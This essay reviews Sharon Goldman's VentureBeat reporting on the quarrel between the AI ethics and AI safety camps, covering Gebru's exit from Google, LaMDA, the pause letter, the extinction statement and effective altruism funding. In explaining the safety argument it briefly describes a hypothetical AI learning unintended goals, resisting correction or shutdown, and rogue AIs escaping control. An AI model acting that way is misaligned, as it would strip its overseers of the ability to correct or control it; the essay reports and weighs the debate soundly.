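# Sharon Goldman's VentureBeat reporting on the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

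## The two camps, and Goldman's first report on their quarrel in 2022

The journalist Sharon Goldman covered artificial intelligence (AI) from the spring of 2022 until March 2024 for VentureBeat, a technology news site aimed largely at people who choose and run software for companies. Talking Biz News printed her farewell note, in which she thanked VentureBeat for giving her the AI beat "six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT". Talking Biz News also reported that she went on to Fortune, and *Goldman launches Ground Level AI* (Roush, 2026) reports that she then started her own newsletter and podcast.

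Goldman's reports are useful because they cover the two years when a disagreement among AI researchers, which few outsiders had noticed, became a public fight. One side worried about the harm that AI was already doing, the other about AI that might one day escape human control. Goldman wrote for managers who needed to know who these people were and why they disliked each other. She usually wrote within days of the event, so her articles have the faults of quick work, but they also record what people said before they knew how things would turn out.

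### What each camp fears

The names of the camps are loose, and members of each camp disagree among themselves. People in the "AI ethics" camp study and oppose harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and the exploitation of the workers who label training data. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, became known for this kind of research. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while all three misclassified less than 1% of lighter-skinned men.

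Gebru's remedy is as much political as technical. In Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), she called for structural change in the institutions that build AI. In Time's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), she wanted people harmed by technology to "imagine the future that they want".

The "AI safety" camp starts from the way engineers make these systems. Engineers train a modern model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result is hard to read. The worry, as Growiec (2025) summarises it, is that nobody truly understands or can control what happens inside these networks, and that their abilities keep growing anyway as companies make them bigger. He also borrows Stephen Hawking's point that no law of physics stops a machine from computing better than a brain.

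The rest of the argument is that a system can score well in training and still have learned a goal its makers did not intend. Being switched off would hinder almost any goal, and having more resources would help, so a capable enough system would have a reason to resist correction. The argument does not assume that the system hates anyone or feels anything.

Safety researchers therefore worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and about what might follow it. They use "existential risk", or x-risk, for the worst outcome, in which humanity dies out or its future is permanently ruined. They want research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, and they want systems tested before release. Some also want limits on building stronger systems, the demand behind the "pause letter" of March 2023. Sceptics most dispute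 the step about goals, because in 2022 it rested more on reasoning and small experiments than on the behaviour of deployed systems.

Much of the money in AI safety, and many of the people, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that protecting humanity's long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists reason that if a trillion people could live in the future as long as nothing goes badly wrong, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, more than almost any charity working today. Critics reply that nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of extinction, so the calculation can justify whatever the person doing it already favoured. Fearing AI doesn't require longtermism, though, because someone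 who expects a catastrophe within ten years needs only to care about people who are alive now.

Researchers in the ethics camp complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting today. They add that it flatters AI companies by implying that their products are very powerful. People in the safety camp answer that future harms can still be serious, and that their critics judge the argument by the wealth of its funders.

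Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council who calls himself a "friendly skeptic" of the more futuristic worries, traced many of these disputes to critics' fear that talk of extinction would crowd out "pressing issues about social justice and control". He asked both sides not to let the debate turn into a witch-hunt. His diagnosis seems right, but it leaves open whether attention to one cause must reduce attention to the other, and in 2022 both camps were mostly guessing about that.

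### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's exit from Google

In 2020, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* with the linguist Emily Bender and her student Angelina McMillan-Major, both at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next. Google had a great deal at stake in such models.

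The four made several arguments, which do not stand or fall together. The first was about cost. They cited an estimate that one especially heavy training procedure had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year, and they pointed out that the people who suffer most from a warming climate are seldom the ones who benefit from the models. (Google engineers later argued that the estimate was 88 times too high for a company with Google's equipment.)

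The second was about data. The paper argued that text from the internet will "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints" because some people write far more of it than others. OpenAI had gathered the training text for its model GPT-2 by following links posted on the forum Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30. Filtering can make matters worse, because a list of banned sexual words removes abuse and pornography but also much of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. The paper called for developers to collect less text and document what they collected.

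"Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from a third argument, that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how often such words occur together, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that readers supply the meaning, and do so so readily that they mistake fluent text for the work of a mind. As an example of the harm caused by trusting fluent output, it cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation program turned his "good morning" into a call for violence. It also argues that the race to build larger models was pulling researchers away from better ways to study language.

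The argument about data would hold even if the argument about meaning were wrong, because a system that understood every word could still have picked up prejudices from its training data.

Google's managers objected to the paper before its publication. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, describes a video meeting in late November 2020 with an executive, Megan Kacholia, that left Gebru in tears. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Her job at Google ended on December 2. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal.

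Accounts of the exit still differ. Google maintained that Gebru had offered to resign and that it had accepted. Gebru told Ethan Zuckerman, who interviewed her for a podcast, that she was "unequivocally fired in the middle of my vacation" and found out when she could not log in to her work account. Those who call it a firing give different reasons for it. The biography in Family Action Network's *Timnit Gebru, Ph.D* attributes it to her complaints about discrimination at work and does not mention the paper. She had sent colleagues an angry email about Google's record on diversity in the same days, so the two causes are hard to separate. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing violations of its code of conduct.

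A year after leaving, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press described its purpose as research from the viewpoint of the people and places most likely to be harmed by AI. The institute also holds that AI "is not inevitable", as Family Action Network puts it. In this it disagrees with many in the safety camp, who expect somebody to build AGI and want to make sure it goes well.

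Gebru also criticized journalists. She told Julia Angwin of The Markup that researchers who uncover harms get little money, while reporters interview executives and present language models as "some magical intelligent being". She thought the press should have been checking Silicon Valley's power but was adding to it.

### LaMDA and "peak AI hype"

Goldman first reported on the dispute soon after she took up the AI beat. On Saturday, June 11, 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. Goldman's article, headlined "'Sentient' artificial intelligence: Have we reached peak AI hype?", appeared that Monday.

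In VentureBeat's *‘Sentient’ artificial intelligence*, Goldman described how Lemoine began by testing LaMDA for hateful language and went on to teach it transcendental meditation, ask for its preferred pronouns and leak transcripts of their conversations. She quoted him complaining that the Post should have written about LaMDA instead of him, since it had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what rights it had. She also repeated the Post's report that he was ordained as a "mystic Christian priest" and had studied the occult. Those details make the story more entertaining and encourage readers to dismiss him, but they are irrelevant to whether LaMDA could feel.

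Goldman began the case against him with Bender's comments to the Post. Bender said that people have built machines that produce words mindlessly, but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them", and added that terms such as "learning" and "neural nets" suggest a false likeness to the brain. Goldman then turned to Twitter, where Mitchell and the machine-learning pioneer Thomas Dietterich were among those posting long threads. Vice quoted part of Mitchell's thread, in which Mitchell wrote that language models develop "in an observational context", meaning that they see how people communicate without taking part. Goldman introduced Mitchell as "famously fired from Google, along with Timnit Gebru, for criticizing large language models". This presented the ethics camp's account of a disputed event as fact.

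Nearly everyone in the field agreed with her sources on the main question, whether LaMDA was sentient. Fortune (2022) found that almost every member of a "normally combative group" thought it was not. Google had already put Lemoine on paid leave, saying he had leaked confidential information, tried to hire a lawyer for the chatbot and approached members of the House Judiciary Committee. It fired him that July. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Lemoine saw himself as another ethics researcher whom Google had punished for speaking up, like Gebru and Mitchell.

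The two women did not return the compliment. They wrote in the Washington Post on June 17 that they had foreseen this. AlterNet's *These former Google researchers warned about the limits of artificial intelligence* (2022) credits their paper with predicting claims of sentience. That is a slight overstatement, since their warning was about readers finding meaning and intent in fluent text, but Lemoine's case was a very clear example of that.

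Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Johnson (2022), in *LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap*, that the story people hear about AI is "mainly based on lies to sell products". Tech Newsday's *Experts Reject Google Engineer’s Claim That AI Is Sentient* (2022) reported that Meredith Whittaker, who had also worked at Google, called the debate over sentience a distraction that takes pressure off the big companies. The ethics camp would soon make the same complaint about talk of extinction.

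The first complaint supports the second less than it seems to. The safety camp's argument is about what a system can do and which goals it pursues, so it applies equally to a machine without feelings. Lemoine's mistake about LaMDA's inner life was not evidence about how capable its successors would be. A headline about "peak AI hype" treats these two questions as one. It was also a poor forecast, since ChatGPT came out five months later.

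Goldman developed the distraction theme in that Thursday's edition of VentureBeat's AI Weekly newsletter, asking whether worry about "smart" AI was drawing attention from the ethics of how people use "dumb AI". She quoted nobody from the safety camp. Bradford Newman, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, told her that bias was already happening, while sentient AI was not happening now "or anytime remotely soon". David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson, remembered someone objecting that IBM had enslaved a sentient being and was making it play *Jeopardy!* against its will. He wanted companies to explain plainly how the programs work.

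She had come closer to that camp's concerns a month earlier, in a VentureBeat newsletter about AGI. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had declared "The Game is Over!" after his colleagues unveiled Gato, a single system that could both stack blocks and write poetry. He thought the remaining work was mostly making such models bigger and better. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that scale was necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody knew how many new ideas were still missing. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Gato did not understand language and that nobody could trust it with important work. Goldman concluded that most experts did not expect AGI soon, and added a "whew!" But LeCun's point also means that nobody can be sure the wait will be long.

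### Sparrow, Galactica and the break over effective altruism

The camps were sometimes closer in practice. In September 2022 VentureBeat covered Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. DeepMind had paid people to judge the bot's answers, trained it on their preferences, and trained a second model to detect when it broke rules such as "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher and the lead author of the Sparrow paper, said DeepMind was holding the bot back because of its "biases and flaws of other types". He wanted outside experts and the public to help write the rules.

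An ethics researcher could have said the same. But DeepMind also hoped, The Decoder reported, that talking with machines would help people correct systems "too complex to understand without machine help". That is exactly the safety camp's problem, so the same engineering served both camps.

In November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demonstration within three days, as VentureBeat's AI Beat column reported. One admirer had expected the model to avoid the usual faults because it was trained on scientific papers instead of the open internet, but users soon got it to produce antisemitic text and convincing nonsense. The result fits "Stochastic Parrots" fairly well, especially the paper's argument about meaning, since cleaner data had not stopped the model from making things up.

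The same column also included a jab at the other camp, noting that one of the best-funded AI safety start-ups had taken most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried. He was the best-known donor in effective altruism, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt on November 11 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. The collapse led reporters to look into what else he had funded, which included AI safety.

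Gebru used the moment to publish an essay in Wired on November 30. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) described EA as an "overwhelmingly white male group" that had gained "alarming levels of influence". She wrote that the movement was now driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name of safety.

Knowing who belongs to a movement and who funds it helps a reader see some of its blind spots, but it cannot settle whether AI could escape control. Her claim about the race is more serious and has some support. People who feared AGI helped found OpenAI and later Anthropic, and both companies build the kind of model she was warning about. But effective altruists are harder to blame for the whole race, because Google had built LaMDA and Meta had built Galactica for their own commercial and scientific reasons.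 OpenAI released ChatGPT the same day the essay came out.

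## The pause letter and the extinction statement, March to June 2023

On the night of Sunday, March 26, 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, tweeted that the chatbot had taught itself advanced chemistry. Gizmodo reported that he also said nobody had programmed it to do this and that it "decided to teach itself". He added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." The tweet annoyed many AI researchers. Gebru asked him not to spread misinformation, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that every sentence was incorrect.

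That was a little harsh. A language model does pick up chemistry from its training text. But engineers choose the text and run the training, and the model doesn't decide to study anything.

### A charge of disinformation

Goldman asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian about the tweets. He is a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House and helped write its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He told VentureBeat that this kind of talk was disinformation, "an organized campaign of fear-mongering". He thought its purpose was to make people ignore existing AI by getting them to react to a sentient AI that doesn't exist.

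He gave two examples of what they were ignoring. He said tax authorities audit Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white taxpayers because of an automated decision system. The example is well chosen because the system isn't a language model, so the harm doesn't depend on how capable language models are or will become. His other example was the claim by some people that ChatGPT could staff a suicide hotline. He said that callers would get hurt. Society could wait for that to happen, or it could put any system used on such a hotline, ChatGPT or not, under strict guidance.

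His concern about the hotline fits poorly with the rest of what he said. He had just told Goldman to stop worrying about "a hypothetical that might be coming", but this was a future harm he expected and wanted to prevent. Safety researchers reason in the same way, though the route from a language model to a catastrophe is longer and has more disputed steps. It is easier to picture how a chatbot might fail a suicidal caller.

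He also blamed ChatGPT's designers for encouraging the confusion. The program shows three dots, as if it were thinking, and then displays its answer one word at a time, as if somebody were typing. He called this deceptive. His criticism of the dots is fair, but a language model does produce its answer piece by piece.

The charge of an organised campaign is the weakest part of the interview. Venkatasubramanian said he didn't know who was behind it, and as evidence he mentioned deepfake demonstrations in Washington and San Francisco and some opinion pieces in the New York Times. He may have had in mind "If we don't master AI, it will master us", by Harari, Harris and Raskin, which Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites as scaremongering by a respectable newspaper. People who share a fear and lobby together are organised, but "disinformation" implies that they know they are spreading falsehoods,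 and he offered no evidence of that. Goldman asked whether Senator Murphy was trying to deceive anyone. Venkatasubramanian said no, the senator was "just genuinely concerned", and she did not ask how he knew that the others were being deceptive.

Senator Murphy's fear of AI did not distract him from the companies developing it. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes him accusing the leading AI firms of a "fraud" on the public and calling for more regulation.

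### The pause letter

On March 29, three days after the tweets, Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on an open letter that did come from an organised, public campaign. The letter was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, and its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

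The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

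The pause letter gave reasons from both the ethics and safety camps. It asked whether people should automate away all the jobs and let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. It also asked whether they should risk losing control of civilisation and build "nonhuman minds" that might replace them.

Goldman's report for VentureBeat placed the letter in the context of a "fierce debate" over AI's "stomach-churning risks, both short-term and long-term". She quoted the letter at some length and noted that it raised concerns besides superintelligence, then turned to its critics.

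Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, tweeted that the letter "further fuels AI hype", made it harder to tackle harms already happening, and would probably benefit the companies it set out to regulate. He and his colleague Sayash Kapoor listed some of those harms, according to Fortune (2023): misinformation from careless use, the unpaid exploitation of artists' and writers' work, and leaks of personal data. They complained that the letter proposed nothing to reduce them. That complaint overlooks the parts about liability, audits and watermarks, but it is fair to the main demand, a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the pause would not affect systems already on the market, so every harm they listed could have continued throughout it.

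It is harder to believe that the companies would benefit from this letter. Warning that a product might end civilisation does advertise its power, but the letter also asked OpenAI to stop work on its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign it and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said the letter's hypotheticals were not "reasonably grounded in the reality of large machine learning models". He strongly endorsed giving independent outsiders access to large models to audit them. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, also wanted regulation and audits, and called the letter "more BS libertarianism". That label is odd for a request that governments halt private research. The letter also already included a call for the audits that both critics wanted.

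Bryson's better point was that the letter did not acknowledge the European Union's AI Act, which was already well advanced. She also asked why the signers, if they wanted a moratorium, weren't working through UNESCO or the Internet Governance Forum. The institute replied that it had supported the AI Act, though the letter did not mention that support, and that UNESCO was already using the letter to press governments for faster progress on its own AI ethics principles.

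Bender disagreed at a more basic level. She tweeted that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", but about concentrated power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one. If she is right, limiting the power of the next model misses the problem, because the harm comes from what people do with existing models.

She and her three co-authors also objected to how the letter used their work. It said that "extensive research" showed the profound risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and the first of the twelve works in the supporting footnote was "Stochastic Parrots". The four had argued something close to the opposite, that readers mistake fluent text for intelligence. They answered on March 31 with the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, in which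 they traced the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they said they had proposed in 2021. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They also said they were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organisation. *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) reproduces a passage in which that organisation's vision of the future includes colonising space and creating "trillions of digital people".

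In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, made the more practical objection that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* notes that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million.

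The institute answered the practical point by saying that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy for a model's power. It responded to the concern about hype by conceding that it might be wrong about AGI arriving sooner than many expected, adding, "But if we are not, the implications for our society are profound." It named discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage as present harms, and said that these and the larger risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also cited a news report of a suicide after conversations with a chatbot, which is very close to the harm Venkatasubramanian had warned Goldman about that week.

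The institute agreed that the harms the ethics camp described were real. It did not show that its pause would help with them, and it admitted that the regulation it wanted would take longer than six months.

Goldman reported why Gary Marcus signed the pause letter. He was still "a skeptic" who thought large language models were "shallow, and not close to AGI", but he believed they could "still do real damage". He didn't agree with every part of the letter, but he had not "let perfect be the enemy of the good" because he thought people needed to have this conversation.

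He turned out to be fairly typical. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Others hoped to help cautious companies justify their caution, or to get regulators' attention. The sample is small and limited to people willing to reply to two MIT students, but it is evidence against treating the list of signers as a list of longtermists.

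Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* attributed the letter's argument to "longtermist" critics such as Musk and the objections to "another camp". Goldman's version was less tidy but more accurate because it included Marcus, who had signed the letter Bender was attacking even though he shared her low opinion of the technology.

No laboratory paused. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) took credit for starting "the global conversation about AI risk" and pointed to hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's law. Some of that would have happened without the letter, because the Europeans were already well along with their law, as Bryson had said in March.

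### The Statement on AI Risk

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The single 22-word sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war but, unlike the March letter, did not ask for a pause. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman signed this time, though Fortune (2023) remarked that so short a statement hardly offered the nuance he had found lacking in the March letter.

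The sentence gives no probability, date or reason, so as an argument it depends entirely on who signed it. The center's stated aims were to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

Goldman's report came out the next day. She wrote that "top AI researchers" were pushing back against the "doomer" narrative, and that most people in the field neither work on x-risk nor worry much about it. She attributes the second claim to her sources by ending the sentence with "they emphasize", but she also endorses it by opening with "The truth is". The article quotes none of the statement's signers.

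Sara Hooker ran Cohere for AI, the non-profit research arm of a company that sells language models. She described a "topsy-turvy world" in which the public thought concern about existential risk was the field's dominant view. At a large machine-learning conference in early May, it had been a "fringe topic", and the few researchers who raised it told her they felt marginalised. She was glad that some people worked on long-term risks, but thought too many did, given how poorly anyone can estimate such risks. She would have preferred more attention to models that make things up, that serve some parts of the world badly, and that outside researchers can't audit.

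Hooker was well placed to know what people discuss at conferences. But researchers go to conferences to present results, and studying the danger from systems that don't exist yet produces few results, so the topic would be rare there whether or not the danger was real. And if x-risk was so marginal inside the field, it can't have crowded out much other research there, so any crowding out had to happen in newspapers, legislatures and foundations.

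Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that reporters often present existential threats as fact, and that repetition makes it seem normal to believe that only threats to civilisation matter. He said this drowns out other voices, often those of people from marginalised groups who have experienced harms from AI first-hand or second-hand. Worry is "in infinite supply", he said, but research money and attention are limited. He described his opponents as ranging from people convinced that humanity had already crossed a threshold to people who were waiting to see, and he granted that the people who wrote the statement accepted that one can worry about both kinds of harm. But he had not seen evidence of existential risk that he found "highly credible".

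Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had tried to answer this objection on the day of publication. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he said that governments and industry should address extinction risk while they also "grapple with immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment". A week later the center's newsletter went further and backed proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp. One would make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, from copyright infringement to chemical weapons, and another would let humans override an AI system's decisions.

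This is a good reply on laws, since one liability law can serve both camps. It answers Riedl's point about money and attention less well, because a grant or a front page can't go to two causes at once. The Center for AI Safety also remembered the recent past quite differently from Riedl, and each camp thought it was the one struggling to be heard. The center noted in its newsletter that only a few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction.

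Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, cited a tweet in which Gebru compared the constant talk of x-risk to a DDoS attack, which sends a website so much traffic that nobody else can reach it. Jernite thought the attention to x-risk put social pressure on researchers who study current risks. He also suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Some of the people warning of extinction wanted governments to license AI developers. A company that says its technology could kill everyone can argue that it should help write the rules, and a large company can afford a licence that a small rival cannot. Jernite pointed out that OpenAI was meanwhile threatening to leave the EU if it found the rules there too strict.

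OpenAI's conduct makes the suspicion reasonable. The suspicion fits the professors who signed much less well, since most of them had no product to protect. The center also used its newsletter to criticize Microsoft for celebrating an AI race and OpenAI for rushing out plugins. Hugging Face had an interest too, because it hosts models that anyone can download, which a licensing scheme might have made difficult. Jernite said he was tempted to write a counter-letter but would rather get on with his own work, since "You can't [push back] every five minutes."

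Thomas Dietterich, whom Goldman had cited against Lemoine the year before, was "baffled" by the signers. He said most AI researchers outside deep learning thought industry and the press were "wildly over-reacting" to the fluency of language models. Among computer risks, he worried most about cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, and he expected better AI to help people design them. He also told readers to consider funding, saying that the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and similar bodies raise money by persuading donors that the danger is real. He did not doubt their sincerity, and said that researchers like him likewise get funding by persuading governments and companies that better AI will bring benefits.

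Dietterich is more persuasive because he applied his argument about incentives to himself, which few people in this dispute did. But since by his own account everyone involved has an incentive, the argument is a weaker reason to side with him. He tried to offer another reason by contrasting the "concrete advances" of ordinary research with warnings that "remain extremely vague".

The one-sentence statement did not explain how AI could cause extinction. Within weeks, Hendrycks and two colleagues at the center supplied some detail in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which sorted the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. The cyberattacks Dietterich mentioned would fit under malicious use, so he was closer to the center's position than his bafflement suggests. Marcus, though,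 still found the extinction scenarios "not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*).

Goldman also cited two people she had not interviewed. Meredith Whittaker had told Fast Company that Hinton was on an "autumn-years redemption tour" after failing to support Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they took real risks. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, had insisted that AI would be a key part of the solution to existential risks. The article presents both as opponents of the "doomer" narrative, and a reader could easily miss that they would have disagreed over almost any actual law. Whittaker wanted to curb the corporations that build AI, while Ng had called a government moratorium "awful innovation policy".

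### Kyunghyun Cho on "hero scientists"

In early June, Goldman followed this by interviewing Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, whose work on machine translation helped lead to the design underlying ChatGPT. VentureBeat quoted Cho at length. He had studied under Bengio, and he mainly criticized how people were using Bengio's name.

Cho said machine learning has always been the work of thousands of people over decades, not of a lone scientist who emerges from twenty years in a laboratory with AGI. Yet the letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top", and the press treated the two men's fears as findings. Estimates of how likely a future event is, and how bad it would be, always involve subjective judgement. Hinton and Bengio were entitled to their judgements, but their prizes did not make those judgements scientific results. The center's press release supports Cho's criticism, since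 it advertised three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and "the top two most cited computer scientists".

Cho was also sad about a Senate hearing on May 16, at which Altman, Marcus and an IBM executive had testified. He had read the whole transcript and found no proposal for dealing with AI's immediate harms or spreading its immediate benefits. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised military uses of AI, Cho said, Altman had nothing specific to suggest. The senators had mentioned some present harms, however. The introductory remarks in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) include the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality.

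The interview ran under the headline *Top AI researcher dismisses AI ‘extinction’ fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative* (2023), which overstates how far Cho dismissed those fears. He said that rogue AI could "of course" be dangerous, and that a letter ruling it out completely would be ridiculous. When Goldman asked what he believed about the risks, he declined to say, because he was "just one individual" and his authority was "not well-calibrated". He preferred to show his students small, useful projects, and he was spending half his time designing antibodies and drugs at the biotechnology company Genentech. The headline's description of him as a top researcher is also awkward, because he had just argued against deferring to top researchers.

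Goldman did challenge Cho by pointing out that Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement, but elsewhere she took his side. She asked why talk of existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room", Cho's own phrase, as if he had already shown that it was. Later she told him it "seems strange to me" that effective altruists fund many of these petitions "behind the scenes". But the Center for AI Safety had disclosed where most of its money came from, as a note in the published interview acknowledges, and the best-known backer of the pause letter's publisher was Elon Musk.

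Cho answered that he was "not a fan" of effective altruism and that the movement was "actually driving the whole thing around AGI and existential risk". He said too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". That may describe some of the organisers, but Hinton, the most famous signer, said he had changed his mind because he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

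## From arguments to money and appointments, July 2023 onward

In July 2023 Elon Musk announced an AI company, xAI, with Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement six weeks earlier. Until then Goldman had written mostly about what the two camps believed. In her article on the appointment she asked who funded and employed the people worried about extinction, and she returned to the subject in three later articles.

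### Four laboratories and their ties

VentureBeat called the appointment "the clearest sign yet" that xAI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were bringing ideas about existential risk to the public. Goldman compared the four laboratories.

| Laboratory | Stated mission | On AGI and x-risk | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Understand the universe | Musk thinks a "maximally curious" AI would be the safest kind | Musk called the writings of an EA founder "a close match for my philosophy"; Hendrycks has Open Philanthropy funding |
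| OpenAI | Make AGI that benefits all of humanity | Promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence | $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017; its head of alignment reportedly identifies with EA |
| Google DeepMind | Understand and recreate intelligence | Its chief executive openly aims for AGI and discusses the risks | Some researchers identify as effective altruists; its chief executive has spoken at EA conferences |
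| Anthropic | Help society through "transformative AI" | Many employees fear that badly controlled AI could take over | Many early hires were effective altruists; much of its first money came from donors close to the movement |

These ties differ greatly in strength, since a $30 million grant can change what an organisation does and a conference talk probably can't. Goldman noted that Sam Altman had completed a course from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, though he had also publicly criticized effective altruism. His criticism suggests that taking the course is weak evidence of a person's loyalties.

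Goldman quoted Gebru's claim, from an essay in Wired, that the money had "shaped the field of AI and its priorities" to the detriment of marginalised people. She also reused her earlier quotations from Hooker, Riedl and Cho. But some of the money followed beliefs that people in the field already held. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, before effective altruism had its name, and Musk had reportedly left OpenAI because he thought it was not developing AGI safely enough.

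Hendrycks was the only person in the article who answered the charge, in comments taken from a Boston Globe interview. He said he had never been an EA adherent, "even if he brushed up against the movement", and that AI safety is separate from it. Goldman countered that Open Philanthropy provided over 90% of his center's budget and that 80,000 Hours had first interested him in AI safety. Both could be right, because a funder can influence a researcher who doesn't share its beliefs. His denial therefore did not answer her concern about the money.

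TIME reported that Hendrycks emailed a senior xAI employee to ask how the company would approach safety, and met Musk only late in the hiring process. He considered competition between companies the largest risk factor, and would rather advise a strong new competitor than leave it without his advice. The choice was defensible, but it also lent a safety researcher's reputation to one more competing company.

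### The links Goldman missed

On December 15, 2023, Goldman published an article about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, told her that guarding the weights of its model Claude was his top priority. Sella Nevo of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the American government, thought AI could plausibly matter greatly to national security within two years, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon. President Biden had recently issued an executive order requiring developers of powerful models to report how they protected the weights.

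The day after her article came out, Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape the executive order and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy. The following Tuesday, Goldman admitted that she had "at least in part" missed the story. She searched the web and an online forum for effective altruists, and VentureBeat published the seven connections she found under the headline "The widening web of effective altruism in AI security".

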